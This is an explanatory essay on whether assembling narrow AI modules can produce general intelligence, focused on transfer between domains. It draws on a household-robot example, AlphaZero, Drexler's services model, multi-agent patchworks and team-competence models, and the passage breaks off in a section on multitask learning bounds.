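# Can narrow AI systems be combined into a general intelligence? The role of transfer between domains

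## The claim and the terms needed to test it

For most of its history, AI research produced narrow systems, meaning programs built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks, such as transcribing speech or playing chess. General intelligence is the ability to do well on a wide range of tasks, including ones the system was not built or trained for. One proposed way to achieve it is to combine narrow systems, adding more until together they cover a wide enough range of tasks. Opponents argue that this cannot be sufficient, because using lessons from one domain to learn or act in another is a separate capacity that none of the narrow systems has and that no way of connecting them supplies.

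A household robot might have three parts, each built by a separate team. A speech recogniser turns speech into text, an object detector turns camera images into a list of objects and their positions, and an arm controller turns commands such as "grasp the object at this position" into joint movements. Each part works well, and the robot can fetch cups, clear the table and load the dishwasher on request. Then its owner tells it that there is a spider in the bath and asks it to put the spider outside without hurting it, a task none of the builders had planned for. The recogniser transcribes the request correctly, but the detector has no label for spiders and reports an empty bath, and the controller's gentlest grip is the one for wine glasses. Most people would use a glass and a postcard. The robot can pick up both, but none of its parts can work out that it should use them to catch the spider.

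### Parts and wiring

Each of the robot's parts is a module, which means that it has its own job, its makers built or trained it separately, and the rest of the system reaches it only through its inputs and outputs. An interface is what one module passes to another. The recogniser passes a transcript, and the detector passes a list of labels and positions. The international standard *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC, 2022) defines an AI component more loosely, as a "functional element that constructs an AI system", with no condition on how the element is made or how other elements reach it.

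Those conditions matter because an interface discards information. The transcript records the owner's words but not the alarm in the owner's voice. The detector's list loses more, because it has room only for labels that the builders chose. Activity in the detector's inner layers may well separate a bath with a dark spot from a clean one, but nothing about the spot reaches the arm. In exchange, engineers can work on each part separately. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026), an independent monograph, counts this among the strengths of narrow systems, because people can combine them, test them in isolation, and replace one with a better version without redesigning everything around it.

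An assembly is a system made by joining modules without training them together. It may have an orchestrator, the part that determines which module does what and in what order. In the robot, the orchestrator could be a few hundred lines of handwritten rules. For example, if the transcript contains "fetch", the orchestrator looks up the noun in the detector's list and sends the object's position to the arm. The request about the spider does not contain "fetch", and no other rule applies to it.

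### How much "general" should ask for

Whether an assembly could be generally intelligent depends a good deal on the definition. ISO/IEC describe general AI as a system that handles "a broad range of tasks" to a satisfactory level, though they note that people often use the term in a stronger sense, for systems that can do every task a human can. A big enough assembly meets the basic definition, because developers can keep adding modules for tasks such as dealing with spiders or blocked drains until the range is broad. Kriuk sees this as the weak point of all definitions based on breadth, since a very large collection of narrow abilities can come close to meeting them while lacking whatever they were meant to capture.

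Goertzel (2023), who brought the term "artificial general intelligence" into wide use, gives a more demanding definition in *Generative AI vs. AGI*. Goertzel expects a generally intelligent system to handle problems quite unlike those its creators anticipated, and to carry knowledge from one problem or context to others. A narrow system, among other things, cannot generalise what it has learned to contexts of a very different kind. These descriptions are reasonable, but they are a poor basis for a test because they settle by definition which systems can transfer knowledge, leaving very little to find out. Kriuk's own definition of narrowness has a similar drawback. Kriuk calls a system narrow when a human has to change it before it can cope with a changed context, and most large pretrained models are narrow by that definition.

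It is better to define a narrow system by what people built it for. The definition of general intelligence should require that it extend to unforeseen tasks, but not specify how. The spider is then a fair test of the robot, and whether the robot needs transfer to pass remains an open question. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) supports separating transfer from the ability to handle unforeseen tasks, because it treats breadth, adaptation and transfer as distinct ingredients of generality.

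Having parts should not by itself count against a system. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend evaluating a system as a whole, including any built-in tools or modules, and point out that the human brain has modules too. They concede that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on the equipment around it, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. But their list of ten cognitive faculties has a separate entry for learning, so a robot that does its existing chores perfectly could still score badly.

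### Doing many things and learning new ones

Transfer is the effect of learning in one domain on learning or performance in another. It is positive when it helps and negative when it harms. If practice at putting lids on pans means the robot needs fewer attempts to lower a glass over a spider, the transfer is positive. If that practice has taught the controller to press down until it meets resistance, and it therefore presses the glass onto the spider's leg, the transfer is negative.

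Transfer from lids to glasses is near transfer, because the tasks are similar. Far transfer is between tasks that share little on the surface. The most important example for the robot would be text that improves movement, such as thousands of written accounts of people catching spiders that reduce the practice the arm needs. Perkins and Salomon (1992), in *Transfer of Learning*, an encyclopedia article on education, caution that near and far are "intuitive notions that resist precise codification". They mention two puzzles, one about moving rings between pegs and the other about monsters passing globes to each other, that have the same structure but look nothing alike. They also see no absolute line between transfer and ordinary learning, since some detail of the situation always differs. A robot that grips a mug it has never seen before has generalised, but hardly anyone would call that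 transfer.

Measurement helps where the words are vague. Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, a survey of programs that learn by trial and reward, list five measures, each of which compares a learner that has prior experience with one that starts fresh. The prior experience may raise performance on the very first attempts (a "jumpstart"), raise the level that the learner finally reaches, or cut the time it takes to reach some chosen standard. It may also raise the total reward over the whole of practice, and from that total they derive a ratio:

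r = (reward with transfer − reward without transfer) / reward without transfer

If the robot catches 60 spiders in its first 100 attempts after practising on lids, and would have caught 40 without the lids, r is 20/40, or 0.5. A value below zero means negative transfer. Taylor and Stone also distinguish between counting only the time spent on the new task and including the hours spent on lids. The robot can seem to learn quickly when only the new task is counted, but slowly when the hours on lids are included.

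Breadth is the number of different tasks a system does well, and it is distinct from all of these quantities. Imagine two robots that can do the same forty chores, so that a test of those chores can't distinguish them. One has forty separately trained controllers and will need as much practice to learn a forty-first chore as it needed for its first. The other will need only a tenth of that practice because it has already learned the other forty.

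AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, is the clearest real example of the difference. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how a neural network was trained given only the rules of a game. The network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. A search procedure uses these to choose moves as the program plays against itself, and training adjusts the network towards the moves the search preferred and the results that followed. With almost identical settings, this method produced separate players for chess, shogi and Go. The chess player lost none of its 100 games against the champion program Stockfish, the shogi player lost eight of 100 against the champion program Elmo, and the Go player beat an earlier DeepMind program by 60 games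 to 40.

Yet the team trained a separate network for each game, starting from random parameters each time and training for 700,000 steps. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning in games, notes that a trained shogi network cannot play Go well. *What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, part of a 2021 report from AI100, Stanford University's long-running study of AI, draws the same conclusion from AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo and the programs that came after it. It says that the method for producing the players was general but the players themselves were not. One could combine the three networks by adding a switch that recognises the board and selects the matching network. The combined system would beat any human at all three games but would have to learn a fourth from scratch.

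AlphaZero's makers did not attempt transfer between such games, so their work does not show that it is impossible. Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) tested it in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*. They used Ludii, a system that describes more than 500 games in a common format, so that information such as "player one has a piece here" can go in matching parts of the input for different games. They trained networks for 20 hours each using AlphaZero's method, copied the parameters to another game, and played the copy against a network trained on that other game. A network trained on Minishogi, a small form of shogi, won 97% of its games at full shogi with no further training. Small boards allow more training in the same 20 hours, which may explain some of this. The copy won almost no games between most pairs of distinct games.

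After a further 20 hours of training on the new game, copies that moved among games about completing a line often beat networks trained on the new game alone. Many of the copies that moved from Diagonal Hex to Hex, where different connections count towards winning, still lost far more than half their games, so negative transfer persisted even after retraining. The copies had also trained for 40 hours in total, against their opponents' 20, so the better results count as successes only if the first 20 hours are disregarded. For the household robot, the most telling detail may be that parameters could move between games because Ludii gave the games matching inputs and outputs. A speech recogniser and an arm controller do not have matching inputs and outputs.

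### Three ways of joining

The simplest way to join the robot's modules is a cascade, in which each module's output is the next one's input. Sound becomes a transcript, a rule picks out the noun, the detector finds that object, and the arm goes to it. The designer fixes the order in advance. A mistake early in the chain carries over to the later modules, and a request that does not fit the chain gets no useful response.

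An orchestrator loosens the order. It can call the detector twice, or skip it, or send the arm for a glass before doing anything else, in a sequence that no engineer wrote down. This arrangement is now common: Burnell and colleagues note that current AI systems have access to tools and may call other AI systems. In such products the orchestrator is often a large language model, and that complicates matters. Given the transcript and a list of the robot's commands, a language model might well propose the glass and the postcard, since people have described the trick in writing many times. But a language model trained on text about nearly everything is hardly a narrow system, and if the plan is good, most of the credit belongs to its training and not to the joining. A fair test of assembly has to ask what the orchestrator already knew. (The detector, meanwhile, still returns an empty bath.)

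In joint training, by contrast, engineers train one network on speech, images and arm movements at once. The domains share parameters, so an error in any of them changes numbers that the others also depend on. Engineers hope the network will form a shared representation, an internal encoding that several tasks use. AI100 describes the aim similarly, as training a network on a variety of tasks so that it acquires general-purpose representations and may then need only a few examples of a new task. Engineers would have to measure whether pictures of spiders actually make an arm more careful. Either way, a jointly trained network is not an assembly, because nobody made its parts separately and no narrow interface connects them. Only cascades and orchestrated modules are assemblies in the sense in dispute. Engineers also build mixtures, for instance by training a small connecting layer between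 two finished networks. Such a system is an assembly to the extent that the finished networks stay unchanged.

### The argument in steps

With these terms the case against assembly runs as follows.

1. A generally intelligent system must do well on tasks that nobody foresaw.
2. Some of those tasks call for transfer between domains.
3. An assembly can do only what its modules and its wiring provide for.
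4. Neither the modules nor the wiring provide transfer between domains.
5. So joining narrow systems is not, by itself, enough for general intelligence.

The conclusion leaves room for modules in a generally intelligent system. It denies only that putting them together finishes the job.

Requiring a general intelligence to handle unforeseen tasks is a choice about what "general" means, so no experiment can support or refute it. Someone content with the ISO/IEC definition can reject the requirement without further argument.

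The conclusion depends on the assumption that unforeseen tasks require transfer. An assembly might instead meet new requests by putting old skills in a new order. With 20 skills, there are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible five-step plans. Nearly all of them are useless, and nobody foresaw more than a handful, but fetching a glass, lowering it, sliding a card underneath and carrying everything outside may be just a new sequence of familiar movements. The relevant evidence is how assembled systems perform on requests their builders had not planned for, and especially whether they fail because the orchestrator missed a workable sequence or because no sequence of the existing skills would have worked. Studies of people and animals are also relevant because they show how much flexible behaviour depends on carrying lessons between domains.

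How much the claimed limit on an assembly rules out depends on what "provide for" means. If it means what the designers had in mind, the claim is false, because chess programs can surprise their programmers. If it means what follows from the modules, the interfaces and the orchestrator, the claim is true but rules out little until someone works out what does follow. That requires both mathematics and the study of systems that people have built.

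The claim depends mostly on the absence of transfer from both modules and wiring, which can be tested. A useful experiment would compare separate modules with a network that shares parameters, keeping the data and tasks the same, and measure whether experience in one domain speeds up learning or improves performance in another. Counting the tasks each system can do will not settle the question, just as counting forty chores did not distinguish the two robots. The result could go against the critics of assembly. If shared training gave the arm nothing it could not get from its own data, assemblies would lack transfer, but that would not make them worse.

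## Arguments for and against assembly

Critics and supporters of assembly disagree largely about what a system should do with a task that none of its parts can yet handle. Critics want it to draw on what it has learned from other tasks. Supporters reply that it can put its existing parts to a new use or build another part.

### Learning that carries over

In 2020, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, introduced two terms that are useful to critics of assembly. In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system for each task it has to do. In the generalisation-based approach, the system handles new tasks after little or no training on them because it reuses earlier experience. Ngo compares the task-based approach to electricity, a general technology that needs a separate design for every use. His example of the generalisation-based approach is GPT-2, a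 language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word in a text. It then got the best results of its time on many other language tasks, with no training aimed at them.

Ngo's main argument is that some jobs, such as chief executive, provide too little data to train an AI on them directly. A chief executive sets strategy, chooses whom to hire and writes speeches. Doing any of these well depends on the industry, the company's size and culture, its competitors, its government, and how all of that will change over decades. Nobody can simulate so much of the world as programmers simulate chess, and there are too few real chief executives to learn from. If 10,000 of them each made ten major decisions a year, recording every one would give 100,000 examples a year, and collecting a billion would take 10,000 years. Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward, often takes billions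 of steps on much simpler tasks. Ngo concludes that an AI chief executive would have to learn most of its skills from other tasks with plentiful data. Human chief executives also learn most of their skills from other tasks, since neither evolution nor childhood trains anybody to run a company.

A supporter of assembly might divide a chief executive's job among separate modules for hiring, strategy and speeches, but all of them need the same background knowledge. Without it, the speech module could write a cheerful address for a factory that the strategy module has just decided to close. Engineers could add planned closures to the interface, then pending lawsuits, then the chairman's feud with the finance director, but with each addition they would be doing the chief executive's thinking for the system.

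Ngo concedes that the task-based approach should go a long way where data is abundant, and expected it to produce superhuman self-driving cars first. With the right data, it might automate most of the tasks in medicine, law and mathematics, and with a "herculean" effort, even the chief executive's job. Ngo's argument is therefore about which route is easier, and it gets weaker wherever someone finds an easy way to get data.

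Ngo also treats the two approaches as ends of a spectrum, because people can divide up tasks in different ways. For example, AlphaZero trained by playing against itself and then played opponents with other styles, which could count as one task, or as two tasks with generalisation from one to the other. Either way, the training games were very similar to the later ones, and Ngo claims that many valuable jobs will require AI to generalise from much less similar experience.

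Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the risks of advanced AI, defines intelligence as the ability to steer events towards a goal efficiently and across many domains. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but humans learn to do both. A beehive next to a beaver lodge is a sort of assembly. Together the animals produce honeycomb and dams, so a test that counted structures would rate them equal to a human who had learned both crafts, even though only the human could begin to work out how to build a bridge.

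The comparison doesn't explain what the human has that the animals lack. In Filan's 2022 podcast interview, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo credits Yudkowsky with the idea that intelligence is closely linked to abstraction, the ability to step back and see a higher-level pattern. Ngo mostly agrees, but doubts that abilities which go together in vastly superhuman systems must also go together in systems only somewhat better than people. That doubt helps the case for assembly, because the fact that breadth, planning and quick learning occur together in humans doesn't mean engineers have to produce them together.

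### Transfer and incompatible parts

In a clip transcribed as *Demis Hassabis: Transfer learning is key to AGI*, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, describes transfer learning as taking knowledge from one domain to a totally new one and calls it "the key to actually general intelligence". Someone who has played board games for years, for example, can apply many of the same rules of thumb to a new one immediately. Hassabis thinks transfer depends on conceptual knowledge, which a learner has separated from the sights and sounds that first taught it. The household robot has no such knowledge. Its arm controller has learned to be gentle with wine glasses only as a limit on grip force, so neither the detector nor any other component can use that lesson to recognise a spider as fragile.

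The board-game example does not fully support the claim, because board games are much alike and a person who learns a new one quickly has shown only near transfer. Soemers and colleagues found that even networks transferred between board games often did badly unless the games were closely related. Separate evidence is needed to show whether general intelligence also depends on far transfer, such as from reading to grasping objects.

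Hassabis also accepts systems built from parts. In a lecture at Oxford, Hassabis (2016) said that Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, could not have played noughts and crosses without complete reprogramming, because nothing in it would have helped with another game. Later in the lecture, Hassabis praised AlphaGo as a modular system that combines pattern recognition with planning, and predicted that full intelligence would need deep learning together with reinforcement learning, memory and other advances. In *Demis Hassabis*, a 2024 podcast episode with Patel, Hassabis pointed to "some transfer" within large models, which sometimes reason better in general after they improve at coding, though he wanted a lot more evidence of it. He said the models also seemed to have picked up concepts implicitly, which five years earlier he would have thought might take another breakthrough.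 He still expected the final system to combine such a model with a separate planning search, so one of its modules would already be very broad.

In an interview published by CMSWire, Hassabis says, "When we say general, we mean general learning." The interviewer objects that current models can search the internet for an answer while the underlying model stays the same, and Hassabis replies that DeepMind is working hard on the problem. Combining parts can easily hide this lack of learning, because a model with a search engine attached can answer questions about a topic that wasn't in its training data without becoming any better prepared for the next one.

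Peter Voss, an AI entrepreneur, objects to assembly on engineering grounds in *No, you can’t get from Narrow AI to AGI*, published in Towards Data Science. The builders of a narrow system can use whatever architecture and data format suits their problem, without regard to other systems. As a result, Voss says, narrow systems are typically too incompatible to combine, let alone to support each other. They also tend to lack transfer, lasting memory and the ability to learn while in use, and developers cannot simply add these afterwards.

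Voss's objection is too strong as a claim about every way of joining systems. The household robot's parts use quite different internal representations, but they can still fetch cups because text and lists of positions are enough for that task. Shared formats can extend this approach. The objection still holds for mutual support between parts. A standard format lets the detector send the glass's position to the arm, but it doesn't let the detector learn from the arm's thousand hours of handling glasses.

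In an interview with Filan, Ngo makes the corresponding argument for a single system. When engineers train a network end to end, one feedback signal adjusts all of it, so training shapes every part to work with the others. Ngo expects one such system to be much more efficient than many separate ones working together. The controlled comparisons in speech, vision and robotics test this prediction.

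### Minds and markets made of parts

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, made the classic argument for assembling intelligence from parts in *The Society of Mind* (1986). Minsky's "agents" are processes too simple to be intelligent on their own, and a mind results from organising enough of them in the right way. In Minsky's example, a child stacks blocks using an agent called Builder, which calls on Add, which calls on Find, Get and Put. Neither Put nor Builder contains any knowledge of what a tower is, and Builder does little more than switch other agents on and off.

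Following the mathematician and educator Seymour Papert, Minsky also argued that some of the most important steps in a child's development come from finding new ways to manage skills the child already has. This answers the critics more directly than the blocks example does, because a system that forms new managers can change what its old parts achieve without retraining them. But Minsky was describing agents that grow up together in one child, and he had no working program that demonstrated the whole theory. The book makes it plausible that intelligence could consist of unintelligent parts, though it leaves open whether anyone could create intelligence by joining parts that separate companies had finished building.

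The economist Robin Hanson defended a related view in a long debate with Yudkowsky that began on their shared blog in 2008. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights into the architecture of a mind might be enough to make an AI powerful in every domain. Hanson thought ability came mostly from content, meaning a great many separate pieces of knowledge and skill, and much less from any one architecture. If Hanson is right, a general system may come from accumulating many such pieces, which many different developers can contribute, rather than from a single discovery.

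Large language models offer some support to both sides. They contain a great deal of content, as Hanson would expect, but they acquired it through one training method applied to one network. Content also helps an assembly only where the parts can access it. The household robot could store every book about spiders and still press too hard if the system controlling its movements could not use them.

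### Building a service for a new task

The most developed proposal for assembly is Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). It envisions a growing collection of services, such as translation, theorem proving and aircraft design, rather than a single artificial mind. Drexler accepts that such a collection is not enough, because general intelligence "requires an open-ended ability to develop novel capabilities". The proposal therefore includes services that build new services, so the collection could keep extending its range even though no single system in it was general.

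A new request first has to reach the right service. Drexler suggests describing both tasks and services as vectors, or long lists of numbers, in such a way that similar things get similar vectors. Neural networks already do this for words, images and products in online shops. A common measure of how close a task t is to a service s is the cosine similarity:

similarity = (t · s) / (|t| |s|)

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, and the bottom line divides out the vectors' lengths. The answer is 1 for vectors that point the same way and close to 0 for most unrelated pairs when the lists have many entries. Speed is not an obstacle, since one search method that Drexler cites can find 100 near neighbours among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds.

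Drexler pictures each service as a tile covering part of a space of tasks. "Put the wine glass on the shelf" falls on a tile. "Put the spider outside" falls into a gap, and then the system has several things to try. It can look for the nearest existing service and train a copy of it further, so that the wine-glass grip becomes the starting point for a spider grip. It can pass the request to a metalearning service, meaning one that has learned how to train new systems quickly. Behind that, Drexler imagines services that do AI research more broadly and search through network designs, training methods and datasets for something that will fill the gap. Each of these covers more ground than the last but is slower and more expensive the first time somebody needs it. (The spider may have left by then.)

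This is a serious answer to the argument against assembly, because it rejects the premise that every unforeseen task requires transfer. AlphaZero's training method does this on a small scale, having produced a shogi player with no help from chess. A system that could do the same for any request would handle new tasks without transfer, but it would need a great deal of practice on each one. A shogi program can play itself millions of times overnight, but a system learning the job of Ngo's chief executive could not practise by repeatedly bankrupting a company. Ngo knew Drexler's proposal and doubted that it would reach superhuman performance on complex tasks.

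Drexler's proposal includes transfer. Drexler writes that reusing one specialised service in many larger systems "is in itself a form of transfer learning", because training it for one setting trains it for similar tasks elsewhere. This is a loose use of the term, since two programs can call the same translator without anything new being learned, but retraining the wine-glass grip for spiders is clearly transfer. Matching requests to services also depends on shared learning. The vector for the spider request will be close to the vector for the wine-glass service only if the vectors record that both involve something fragile. Drexler expects developers to get such vectors by training the representations of tasks and services jointly, so the separate services would be indexed by a shared representation.

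One of Drexler's predictions has held up poorly. In 2019 Drexler found it hard to imagine what it would mean for a single system to generalise across the full range of human knowledge, and expected translation, theorem proving and military strategy to be the work of substantially distinct systems. By 2026, as *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) points out, single general-purpose models had become the industry's dominant product, and developers were ranking them on tests such as one that spans 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law. This removes one reason for thinking that AI would have to consist of separate systems, but it doesn't refute Drexler's proposal, which was meant partly as advice about safety.

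### A patchwork of agents

A newer version of the case for assembly starts from systems that are already broad. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) suggest that general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone. An agent here is an AI model that can take actions, such as using software tools. In their example, four agents produce a financial report. Agent A coordinates the work and asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, analyses the trends, and Agent A then writes up the results. Tomašev and colleagues say the group can do financial analysis, which no member can do alone.

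They give an economic reason to expect more of this. A top model is needlessly expensive for most jobs, so businesses will want cheap specialists and a way to route work among them. Common standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, which let agents find and call tools and one another, make these systems easier to connect. That answers the simpler half of Voss's objection. General ability might then build up slowly as people add skills to the network, or appear suddenly with a better orchestrator. It might also appear without a central orchestrator, if agents can borrow or buy skills directly from each other.

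As evidence that individual agents fall short, the paper reports that most models could complete only software tasks that take a person less than three hours. That figure is out of date, since by late 2026 the best agents often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This weakens the case for a patchwork, because fewer jobs are too hard for a single agent, but the argument from cost still stands.

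It is less clear that the financial report supports Tomašev and colleagues' claim. Agent B has a search engine, and Agent D has permission to run code. With both, Agent A might have written the whole report alone, in which case the group's extra ability came from access to tools. Tomašev and colleagues would also take it as a sign of general intelligence if a patchwork routinely solved tasks that no member could solve alone, across a wide enough range of domains. This test has the same weakness, because a network could pass it by dividing up permissions, without ever getting better at learning something new.

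### Specialists that learn fast

Some researchers think general intelligence is the wrong goal. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that even humans are not general. They say people are good at what mattered for their survival and don't see how much else there is. In their view, Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess only because other humans are so bad at it, and an ordinary computer can now play far better. Hassabis and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of these, so what a brain could do in principle is irrelevant.

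They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" in place of generality. A system would qualify if it could adapt to outdo humans at any task humans can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills, which is close to François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. They expect specialized systems to outperform general ones because resources are limited and because training one network on unrelated tasks can cause negative transfer. In their example, one AI should fold proteins and a different one should fold laundry. They argue that engineers should deliberately combine specialists when a problem needs several.

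This argument relies mostly on transfer, although it sounds like a defence of assembly. Goldfeder and colleagues say that a system must first learn "generic knowledge" to specialise quickly in many different tasks. They recommend getting it through self-supervised learning, in which a network learns by predicting hidden or later parts of its own data. They also recommend world models, which are internal simulations that support planning and "zero-shot task transfer", meaning success at a new task with no practice on it. For example, a laundry-folding system might need only a day's practice because it has already learned how cloth and gravity behave. Its job would be specialised, but it would depend on general training. Goldfeder and colleagues advise developers to let the finished systems differ, but this does not support the idea that developers could train each one from scratch on its own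 narrow data and get fast learning by connecting them.

Drexler, like Goldfeder and colleagues, points to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router inside the network sends each piece of input to a few of many small subnetworks. The subnetworks specialise during training, which both papers take as a sign that specialisation works better even inside apparently general systems. But the router and subnetworks learn together from the same errors, so these models support having specialised parts but provide very little evidence about making them separately.

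### Where the generality sits

Even if an assembly copes with tasks nobody planned for, a critic can object that the orchestrator is responsible. In the household robot, for example, a language model might produce the plan to use the glass and the postcard, while the other modules supply only a camera and an arm. An assembly with a generally intelligent part is generally intelligent in an uninteresting sense, because its generality comes from that part and not from the combination of narrow systems.

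Some supporters of coordination come close to accepting this. Chang (2026), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, argues that language models already hold most of the patterns that general intelligence needs, but lack a layer above them that calls up the relevant patterns, checks the reasoning, remembers commitments and decides when to stop. In one experiment, Chang redirected an ability that leading models already had by giving them two worked examples in which the minus sign meant addition, such as 7 − 4 = 11. Every model then answered 11 to 8 − 3.

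But guidance can only bring out what a system has already learned. Chang reports that three or four examples are enough to fix the name of a familiar animal, while ten may not be enough for one that has rarely come up before. The detector that has no representation of a spider is like the unfamiliar case, and a better orchestrator would not help it much. Chang's design also relies on a language model trained on an enormous range of text, so its generality comes partly from the coordination layer and partly from the underlying model, neither of which is a collection of narrow systems.

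Drexler replies instead that the general ability need not be in any one place. In the services model it is "a pool of functionality" spread over many fairly narrow services that choose designs, pick training methods and run tests. This resembles Minsky's society, but Minsky's agents get simpler at each level down until none needs intelligence, whereas Drexler's reserves get broader at each level back, and a very unusual request reaches the broadest of them. That service has to decide what kind of problem it has been given and what would count as a solution. Drexler says that it too would delegate to narrower services, which may be true, but in 2019 this was a conjecture. Drexler also expected people to keep defining the search spaces for automated searches "for some time to come", and as long as they do, the engineers provide a good part of the system's generality.

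### Firms, markets and what their members know

Supporters can also point out that groups routinely do what no member can. No single employee of an aircraft manufacturer, including the chief executive, could build an airliner. Tomašev and colleagues compare their patchwork to a research institute that takes on problems too broad for any one scholar, and to a market. The market is the better comparison here because it has no coordinator to whom any intelligence it shows could be attributed. People learn from prices what is scarce and what is wanted, so nobody has to understand the whole.

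The weakness of both examples is that their members are people. When a customer asks an engineering firm for something it has never made, the engineers read, ask around, try things and learn. If each of them were replaced with a device that could do only their current job, the firm might keep making its existing airliner only until a supplier changed a bolt. A firm shows that generally intelligent members can achieve more together than apart. That is encouraging for groups of general AI models, including the many copies of a single model that Ngo expects developers to run, but it leaves open whether narrow members would be enough.

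Singer and Garzino Demo want AI developers to build diverse teams of agents, and they base this on a theorem that the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. According to the theorem, under certain conditions a varied group of problem-solvers can be expected to outperform a group of the individually best ones on a hard problem, because when one gets stuck, another can continue. The problem-solvers in the theorem can be extremely simple.

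In a small example, two climbers start at position 0 on a line and may move only forwards and to higher ground. The heights at positions 0 to 7 are 10, 8, 14, 9, 12, 20, 11 and 22, and everything beyond is lower than 10. The first climber can look one or two places ahead, goes to position 2 and gets stuck at a height of 14. The second can look three or five places ahead, goes to position 5 and gets stuck at 20. If they take turns, each starting from where the other stopped, they reach position 7 and a height of 22. Both climbers are simple, and so is the rule for taking turns, so the extra ability here comes from combining them.

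It works because the climbers share a map. They mean the same thing by "position 5" and agree about which way is up, so either can use the other's progress without translation. Singer and Garzino Demo's example from science also depends on shared understanding. Rosalind Franklin's X-ray images of DNA revealed constraints on its structure, and James Watson and Francis Crick, who had different theoretical tools, used those constraints to work out the double helix. All three were trained scientists who could read each other's results. A speech recogniser and an arm controller have no common map, and somebody would have to supply one before either could build on the other's progress.

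The example of groups therefore answers the claim that a whole can never do more than its best part. It also answers the objection that generality comes from the orchestrator, but only if the coordinating rule is simple and the members are narrow. Firms meet neither condition, and markets meet only the first. The climbers meet both, but only on a single problem that they already describe in the same terms. To extend the result to general intelligence, a supporter would need to show that narrow modules with a simple orchestrator perform well on tasks outside the domains the modules were built for.

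Engineers can check this on a working system by changing one thing at a time. With the financial report, they could give Agent A the search engine, the document parser and the code tools, and remove the other three agents. If the reports stayed just as good, the team was a convenience or a way to save money. They could also keep the specialists and replace Agent A with a fixed script. If the script wrote good reports for companies and questions its author had never considered, the ability would come from the specialists and the way they were connected. If both versions failed, the ability would depend on the combination, and engineers could then test whether the team needed less practice with its second unfamiliar assignment than with its first.

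## What mathematics says about joining and sharing

Parts of this dispute concern what follows from given assumptions, and mathematics can address those parts before anyone builds a system. There are useful results on how much a team gains from mixing its members' skills, how much sharing between related tasks reduces the data they need, and what information remains available to a module that receives only another module's summary of the evidence. All of these results rely on simplifying assumptions about work and learning, which often matter as much as the conclusions.

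### What a team gains by mixing skills

In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) of Google DeepMind model firms that can employ people, AI systems or both. They describe each worker by a list of scores. A coder scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and a writer scores 1 and 9. A firm's skills are the averages of its members' skills, and the harmonic mean turns them into a single number:

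competence = 2 / (1/coding + 1/writing)

The coder alone gets 2/(1/9 + 1/1), or 1.8, and so does the writer. A firm with one of each averages 5 in each skill, so its competence is also 5. The harmonic mean penalises weaknesses, which suits work that needs both skills, such as building a program and documenting it. An ordinary average would give 5 to the coder, the writer and the pair, so the gain comes entirely from assuming that neither skill can substitute for the other.

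The "capability envelope" is the set of average profiles that teams drawn from a given group of workers can reach. For the coder and the writer, it is the straight line between (9, 1) and (1, 9). A team of three coders and one writer is on that line at (7, 3), with a competence of 4.2. With more kinds of worker, the envelope becomes a solid shape with the most extreme specialists at its corners.

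This supports the case for combining narrow systems. In the model, when six writers and six coders form two mixed firms, output per person rises from 5.0 to 13.8. Each worker also has a coordination score, which determines how well a firm copes with growth. The twelve specialists produce 158.9 units in a single firm, compared with 165.3 in two firms of six, because handing work over takes up more of their attention in the larger firm. Adding two coordinators who score only 1 for both coding and writing then raises the total to 182.0. An orchestrator could therefore be well worth adding even if it were bad at every task it assigned, although engineers have often struggled to make teams of AI agents coordinate in practice.

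However, an average can never be higher than the highest score that goes into it, so no mixture of coders and writers scores above 9 for coding. If a job also needs a third skill, and everyone scores 0.1 for it, every team they can form scores 0.1 for that skill. With three skills in the harmonic mean, the balanced team's competence drops from 5 to about 0.3, and the only remedy is to hire someone who is better at the third skill.

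In the model, people's skills are fixed, although a real coder who worked beside a writer for a year would probably learn to write a little better. The coders' pay nearly triples when the writers arrive, but their scores stay at 9 and 1. Building on colleagues' work increases the firm's output without changing anybody's skills. The AI systems get better only when Imas and colleagues raise their scores to see what happens to firms and wages. The model therefore supports the claim that an assembly can do far more than its parts alone, but it provides no evidence about transfer, because its workers never learn from one another.

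### How much data sharing can save

Statisticians have studied that question directly. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) considers a learner that faces many related tasks. It divides the solution to each task into a shared representation, which turns raw input into useful features, and a much smaller task-specific part, which turns those features into an answer. In the household robot, the shared representation might turn a camera image into an object's shape, likely weight and fragility, and the part for each chore would use these to work out how hard to grip.

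Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015) proved a more general result of this kind in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*. Without its constants and minor terms, it looks like this:

error ≲ √(C_H/(nT)) + √(C_F/n)

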